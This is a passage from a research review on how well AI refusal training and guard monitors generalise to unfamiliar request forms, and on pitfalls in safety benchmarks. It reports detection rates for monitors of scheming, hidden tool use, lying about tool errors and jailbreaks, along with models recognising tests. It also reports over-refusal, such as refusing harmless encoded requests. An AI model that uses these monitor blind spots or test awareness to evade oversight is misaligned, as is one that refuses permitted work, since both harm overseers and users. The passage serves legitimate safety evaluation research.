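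For websites, the result suggests that adding more harmful subjects to the safety data may do little to help a model refuse when the answer takes an unfamiliar form. But the model can still write a refusal in an article for a fringe site, whereas a set of coordinates has no obvious place for one.

### Guards trained on more kinds of failure

The clearest evidence against relying on variety comes from guards. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven, so the failures were certain to be new to the guards. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations.

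To measure the effect of variety, the researchers added some of the excluded kinds to the training data. They compared the guard with the most varied data, trained on all but one kind, with six guards that each saw only one of the added kinds. They counted a failure as detected by the six if any of them flagged it. This comparison accounts for similarity between the kinds. If the first guard detects more than the six combined, variety has added something that no single kind provides. These are the detection rates for guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

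| Kind of failure left out | Original guard | Any of six guards with one added kind | One guard with all six added kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tool errors | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming against the user | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
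| Manipulating the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use. For jailbreaks, a single guard trained on all the data did worse than the six guards combined, and for most other kinds there was little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

The comparison slightly favors the six guards over the single guard trained on varied data. Each of the six can wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. Training on more varied data improved detection of every kind in the table relative to the original guard.

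Even by that measure, the benefit was uneven across the six models, which differed in size and family. Detection of scheming rose to at least 69% in all of them, but detection of manipulation fell by about three points in two, and detection of insecure code never exceeded about 10%. Insecure code has to be recognised from a few lines of code, whereas the other failures mostly appear in conversation or tool use. As with boxes, the form of the answer may have mattered more than the number of other failures in the training data.

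Feng and colleagues propose that a guard should also check whether a conversation is unlike its training data. Adding one check of this kind raised average detection from 38.8% to 44.8%, but the system then flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Including 20 harmless Swahili examples reduced this to 7.6% without lowering detection. A similar check might flag nearly everything written in an unfamiliar site's style until the developer added a few harmless examples from that site.

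### Why the results differ

Differences in model size explain less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4 is presumably much larger than any of the guards, and larger guards usually generalised better. But Li and colleagues got one of their biggest improvements with Qwen2.5 32B, the model Feng and colleagues used for their largest Qwen guard. The two teams trained it for different jobs on very different data.

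One difference is that an advice conversation teaches more per example. It contains several paragraphs about why one course of action is better than another, whereas a guard's training example has only a single label, safe or unsafe. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, adding reasons to near-copies of the test made far more difference than the near-copies alone. No one in the guard experiment trained guards to explain their labels, which would be the equivalent. Feng and colleagues did give written principles to a model with general instruction tuning and ask it to score conversations. It detected only 18.2% of failures on average, so having the principles in the prompt is evidently no substitute for training on them.

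What the researchers left out of training also matters. The best results came from experiments that tested the same kind of harm in a new setting, as with advice and agents, or a new subject in the same form, as with the robot-safety questions in text. Neuwinger and colleagues' test on 16 untrained languages is of the first type. The guards, by contrast, had to detect new kinds of misconduct, sometimes in a new form as well.

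The boxes in Shayegani and colleagues' study are an exception, because refusals failed to carry over from text even though the harm stayed the same. Reasons alone might not have helped. One of their models, VisionReasoner 7B, writes out its reasoning before giving coordinates. On questions that invite stereotypes, this reasoning supported a refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model gave a location in more than 99% of cases. An agent in Anthropic's tests can at least write an email declining to do something, so its chat training gives it a usable alternative.

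A request to write for an unfamiliar website most resembles the cases where safety training carried over well. The harm is the same, the answer is still text, and only the style and audience are new. It is therefore reasonable to expect a good deal of transfer, particularly from answers that explain the harm. The cases where training carried over badly are a reason to test this.

### Leaving out one source at a time

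Researchers could test it directly by training a model on harmful requests that name many websites, leaving one out, and testing it on that one. They would then repeat the process with a different site left out each time. A simple measure of how much protection carries over is

T = (H₀ − H₋) / (H₀ − H₊).

Each H is the harmful-compliance rate on the left-out site. H₀ is the rate with no website examples in the safety data, H₋ is the rate after training on all the other sites, and H₊ is the rate after training on every site, including this one. If T is 1, leaving the site out made no difference. If T is 0, training on the other sites did not help, and if T is negative, it raised the harmful-compliance rate.

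The same calculation works for two of the experiments above.

| Left out of the safety data | T |
|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench requests | 0.55 |
| TrustLLM requests | 0.88 |
| Text answers, direct harm | 1.18 |
| Boxes, direct harm | −0.09 |

Classifiers also vary widely in leave-one-out tests, which test them on a dataset or domain left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers to detect harmful requests and attacks on AI agents from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. When the test and training examples came from the same datasets, the classifier scored 0.996, where 1 means it ranked every harmful input above every harmless one. The score fell to 0.912 when the whole test dataset was left out of training. Drops were similar or larger for three other models. A small web-agent guard in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025)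 had a smaller drop, from about 93% accuracy in the four domains it had trained on to an average of 90.8% in the one left out.

In Fomin's results, another classifier could identify which dataset an input came from 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the dataset and ignoring the harm. In a test that uses websites, a model could rely on website names in the same way, so each site needs harmful and harmless requests on matching subjects. The test should also use subjects that do not appear in training, or the model could remember them.

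If a model's developer has already trained it to refuse requests naming Wikipedia, leaving Wikipedia out of the new data is a weak test of whether refusals carry over to it. Starting from a pretrained Olmo 3 model would avoid this, provided the instruction-tuning data do not mention the test sites. Some runs should also exclude a whole genre, because Wikipedia is not really an unfamiliar source for a model trained on three other encyclopaedias.

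Three further comparisons would help separate the views:

- **Number of sites.** Train on the same number of examples from 2, 6 or 18 sites. If T rises with the number of sites, variety is helping, and not just the amount of data.
- **Type of answer.** Train one set of models on stock refusals and another on refusals that explain the harm. The surface-wording view predicts a much higher T for the explanations.
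- **Pretraining pages.** Score each site's pages for material similar to the harmful requests. The source-habit view predicts that T will be lowest for the sites with the most of it.

The researchers could test the fourth view by training a guard on answers written for the same sites and calculating T from the harmful answers it misses. They should report over-refusal on the left-out site with each value of T.

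With 20 sites, leaving out one at a time takes 20 training runs for each type of answer. Leaving out groups of four would take only five, though the training data would be slightly less varied. Adding more requests for each site would do little to make up for having few sites, because each site provides only one example of how the model treats a new site.

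## Do refusal tests reflect what models meet in use?

If a model answers 1% of harmful requests in familiar forms and 40% in unfamiliar ones, it would answer 2.95% of the harmful requests on a test where 5% have unfamiliar forms. If 30% of the harmful requests that users actually send have unfamiliar forms, it would answer 12.7% of them. Both rates are accurate, but the test rate is less than a quarter of the rate in use.

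### How the mix of requests sets the score

A test score is a weighted average,

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where each h is the harmful-compliance rate for one form of request and each w is that form's share of the total. In the example, the test gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, and use gives 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 40% = 12.7%.

The mix can also change which model looks safer. Model A below is the one just described, and model B is also invented.

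| Model | Familiar forms | Unfamiliar forms | Test with 5% unfamiliar | Use with 30% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 12.7% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 4.1% | 4.6% |

If evaluators publish a rate for each form, anyone can recalculate the average for a different mix, provided the test included every form in that mix. The rates also have to be precise enough. If 5% of the requests in a 500-request test use unfamiliar forms, that is only 25 requests. If model A answers 10 of them, the 95% interval for its rate on unfamiliar forms runs from 23% to 59%, and the estimate for use runs from about 8% to 18%. It is better to test a much larger share of unfamiliar requests than users send and give them less weight when calculating the average.

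Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used a similar adjustment to compare how often open models refuse prompts about different social groups. If a group appears mostly in toxic prompts, a model will refuse many prompts about it even if the group's name has no effect on refusals. They therefore calculated each group's refusal rate separately for harmless and toxic prompts, then averaged the two with the same weights for every group. This changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.2 in Teuken, a European model. A test of websites would need the same correction if some sites appeared mainly in harmful requests.

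### What happens when a developer tunes to one test

Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, used reinforcement learning to improve a small guard model that screens users' prompts. The original guard flagged too many harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Zhang tracked progress on XSTest, a set of 450 short prompts in which harmless and harmful prompts use the same alarming words, and then checked the finished guard on other data.

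| Test | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary prompts | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| ToxicChat, real chat traffic | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

On XSTest, the guard seemed much less prone to false alarms than before and missed only six harmful prompts out of 200, up from five. On real chat traffic, the number it missed rose by nearly half.

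Zhang used the original guard's error counts on XSTest to decide what training data to generate first, but did not train on XSTest's prompts. The guard had wrongly flagged 56 harmless prompts and missed only five harmful ones, so the way to improve its score was to flag fewer prompts. Training made the guard more likely to label a prompt safe, which Zhang describes as moving the boundary between safe and unsafe without making it sharper. Half of XSTest's prompts have eight words or fewer, and its harmful ones are probably blunt enough that the guard still flags them after this change. Harmful messages in real chats are often less explicit, so the guard misses more of them.

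Whether the new guard is better depends partly on how many of the prompts it receives are harmful. On ToxicChat, its false alarm rate on harmless prompts was 1.7 percentage points lower, but its miss rate on harmful prompts was 6.6 points higher. It therefore makes fewer mistakes in total if less than about a fifth of the prompts are harmful, which is likely in ordinary use. But a missed harm may be far more serious than a false alarm, and a developer who saw only XSTest results would not know about this trade-off. These results come from a single guard and may not apply to refusals trained into a chat model, though a developer could also tune those to a single test.

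### Refusing everything in an odd form

A model can also score well on harmful requests in an unfamiliar form because it refuses anything in that form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. It measured how often the models refused these requests in plain text and in an encoding that altered their characters.

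| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Most tests of encoded prompts would not show this because they report only the harmful requests, and by that measure all four models look safe and Llama looks safest. Under the encoding, the harm gap (the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests) fell from 82 points to zero for Llama, but only from 81 to 61 for Qwen.

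Each encoded prompt included a sentence announcing the encoding. When the researchers kept that sentence but left the request in plain text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests and Qwen refused 12%. Llama was reacting mostly to the announcement and Qwen to the altered characters. In a test of websites, the words that introduce the site could also cause refusals.

A model can also look safe because it does not understand the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when requests were encoded in Base64. Mistral refused all 200 requests in a different encoding, including the harmless ones, because it could not read them.

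An evaluation that leaves out harmless requests can also miss real improvements. The researchers tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its later training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless encoded requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 20 points to 46.

Of 11 earlier papers that tested models on altered requests, the researchers found only one that also reported, as a control, how often models wrongly rejected harmless requests altered in the same way. Their own evidence comes only from small models, and the size of the effect depends on the encoding. With the second encoding, Llama kept a harm gap of 18 points.

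### Who decides what counts as a failure

Zhang and colleagues also tested their judges, the language models that scored the answers. One judge, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, flagged 61% to 70% of the plain harmless prompts, which contained no jailbreak. The researchers discarded its results because it was in effect flagging most answers that were not refusals. Another judge, meant to detect refusals, had instructions to count an answer that merely repeated the prompt as a refusal, which makes a confused model look safe.

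Mou and colleagues ran into similar problems in *SG-Bench*, an early attempt to test refusals across several tasks and prompt types. No model failed on more than 2.7% of the direct requests. Llama 3 8B failed 66% of the time when it had to choose between a harmful and a harmless answer, but three worked examples in the prompt reduced this to 23%. Asking Claude 3 Haiku to reason before choosing raised its failures from 4% to 14%. Ordinary prompting choices can therefore change the result a great deal.

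Llama 2 13B failed 31.6% of the choices, but nearly half of those failures were not unsafe, because the model had declined to choose. Scores also varied with the judge. On one set of altered requests, ChatGPT's failure rate was 15% when Llama Guard judged the responses and 39% when ChatGPT did. All four judges in that comparison still ranked the six models in the same order.

Rankings are not always so stable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges score 21 models. The over-refusal rates from the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but the harmful-compliance rates were only weakly correlated (0.36). The judges disagreed mainly about answers that combined a disclaimer with partial help. Many of the models rarely gave harmful answers, so a few disputed cases could move a model several places in the ranking.

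The table lists errors from these studies and from earlier ones, with their usual effect.

| Error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Leaving out harmless requests in the same form | Makes models look safer |
| Leaving out the plain versions of the requests | Makes models look safer, because over-refusal caused by the form goes unnoticed |
| Counting confusion or repetition as refusal | Makes models look safer |
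| Not checking whether the model understood | Makes models look safer |
| Counting every answer as harmful | Makes models look less safe |
| Counting a refusal to choose as a harmful choice | Makes models look less safe |
| Telling judges to pick "unsafe" when uncertain, as in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* | Makes models look less safe |

Zhang and colleagues found 12 defects in their own methods. Six made models look safer, and only the defect in the jailbreak judge clearly made them look less safe. They suggest this imbalance arises because a broken test often records no successful attacks, and few people look for bugs when the results are reassuring.

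### Fixed and freshly generated prompts

Public tests also become less useful over time, because their prompts may end up in training data and most models come to score close to 100%. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts for each round of testing. A language model writes the harmful requests, basing them on documented incidents involving AI. Filters remove any that are off-topic or no longer harmful. The benchmark then keeps the prompts that are difficult, unlike existing ones, and good at separating weaker models from stronger ones.

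The table compares safety scores on an existing collection of fixed tests with scores on fresh prompts. The last column shows how often the model answered fresh prompts that sounded risky but were harmless.

| Model | Safe on fixed tests | Safe on fresh prompts | Harmless fresh prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 83.9% |
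| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Five models, including the last three here, scored at least 93% on the fixed tests and less than 70% on the fresh prompts. Deniz and colleagues deliberately selected difficult prompts, which would lower scores even if no model had seen the fixed tests, so the gap doesn't show that the models memorised them. For the same reason, 55.5% is not an estimate of Gemini 3's safety rate in use. A random sample of the fresh prompts, taken before any selection for difficulty, would give a better estimate of how much the fixed tests overstate the models' safety.

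Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Between the fixed and fresh safety rankings it was −0.016, so the fixed score was no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on fresh prompts. The fixed score averaged seven tests of whether models refuse with two that check their output for harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67, so about 84% of model pairs were in the same order. The fixed refusal tests therefore ranked models reasonably well, and most of the disagreement came from averaging them with the harmful-language tests.

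### Why refusal rate alone misranks models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 47 sets of three research requests. The requests in each set asked for the same task, but one had a harmless subject, one a borderline one and one a potentially dangerous one. The paper used Youden's J to measure how well each model distinguished these levels of risk. Youden's J is the refusal rate on the riskiest requests minus the rate on the harmless ones, the same calculation as the harm gap.

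| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Riskiest refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi refused the most but barely distinguished dangerous subjects from harmless ones. Grok ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J. Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest requests, since Opus 4.5 already detected 100% of them.

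J treats every refusal of a risky request as correct, but even the riskiest requests in this test were for legitimate research, and a model could reasonably answer some of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Grok and the Claude models refused them every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 almost never did. Those three had also refused almost none of the harmless requests, so they would score very well on a test that measured only over-refusal. A filter seems to have made many of the Claude refusals, so the Claude results reflect the product more than the model.

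Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Reducing one may still increase the other, as happened when the boundary of Zhang's guard moved. Comparing models from different companies can hide this trade-off because the models also differ in how well they recognise harm.

### Tests built from real conversations

The most direct way to make a test reflect real use is to sample what users send. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, which no longer gave a useful signal. It replaced the set with harder conversations representative of real traffic. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from real traffic and from people trying to provoke failures. It reports fewer unsafe answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than for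 GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these requests are harder than usual, the results can show that one model is better than another but not how often either fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating those frequencies. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. A language model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including disallowed content. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around ten times larger.

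The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which is a serious limit for unfamiliar sources. If one conversation in 20,000 ended with a request for harmful content written for a particular website, and the model answered 40% of those requests, a sample of 1.3 million conversations would contain about 65 such requests and 26 harmful answers. That is enough to notice a problem, but if the requests named 50 different sites, there would be little more than one per site. Evaluators could combine the two kinds of test, using real traffic to estimate how common each form is (w in the weighted average) and targeted tests to measure how often the model fails on it (h).

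Privacy limits this work. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to train on their data, and it removed identifying information first. Users who opt out may ask for different things, and someone planning a crime has a reason to opt out. Outside researchers generally cannot see the conversations.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested whether public chats could substitute for a company's private traffic. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They had five newer OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. For three of the models, the estimates were typically within a factor of three of the rates in real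 traffic, which is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. But errors were about 37 times larger for kinds of failure associated with agents. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it has few long tasks with tools.

Even a perfect sample of requests describes only past use. A new model can attract new uses, and people who want harmful content will switch to whatever form of request gets it. If they discover that naming a certain site works, the share of harmful requests that name it will rise. For these users, a model's failure rate on the form of request it handles worst is more informative than any average.

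### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Models seem less able to recognize tests made from real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests. The traditional tests OpenAI names are coding exercises, so the last figure may not apply to refusal tests. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not behave differently during one. A better experiment would compare refusal rates for the same harmful request presented on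 its own and at the end of a real conversation, with harmless requests as controls.

Some of the failures on unfamiliar forms could also occur because the model doesn't recognize the requests as tests. The best-known refusal tests consist of short, blunt instructions, and a model may refuse them partly because they look like test items. A request for a forum post or a film review would lack that cue, so the model would refuse less often even if the safety data covered such writing well. To rule this out, testers could check whether the model is less likely to identify the unfamiliar requests as tests.

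### A checklist for claims about a new source

If someone claims that refusals carry over to a new source, the main risk is that the test makes the model look too safe:

- How often did the model refuse harmless requests that named the same source?
- Could the model write a convincing harmless text for that source? If not, its refusals may only show that it was confused.
- Did the developer tune the model on this test or on one with similar sources?
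- Could the model tell that it was in a test?

If someone claims that refusals fail on a new source, the test may have exaggerated the failures:

- Did the model refuse the same harmful requests when they named no source?
- Did the judge check what the answer contained, and did it give correct verdicts on plain harmless requests?
- Did the testers select difficult prompts or allow several tries?

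Some questions apply to both claims:

- Did anything else change along with the source, such as the genre, the length or the harmful subject?
- How many sources did the test include?
- Does the result describe the model alone or a product with filters around it?
- Which sources dominate the average, and how common are they among the requests that users send?
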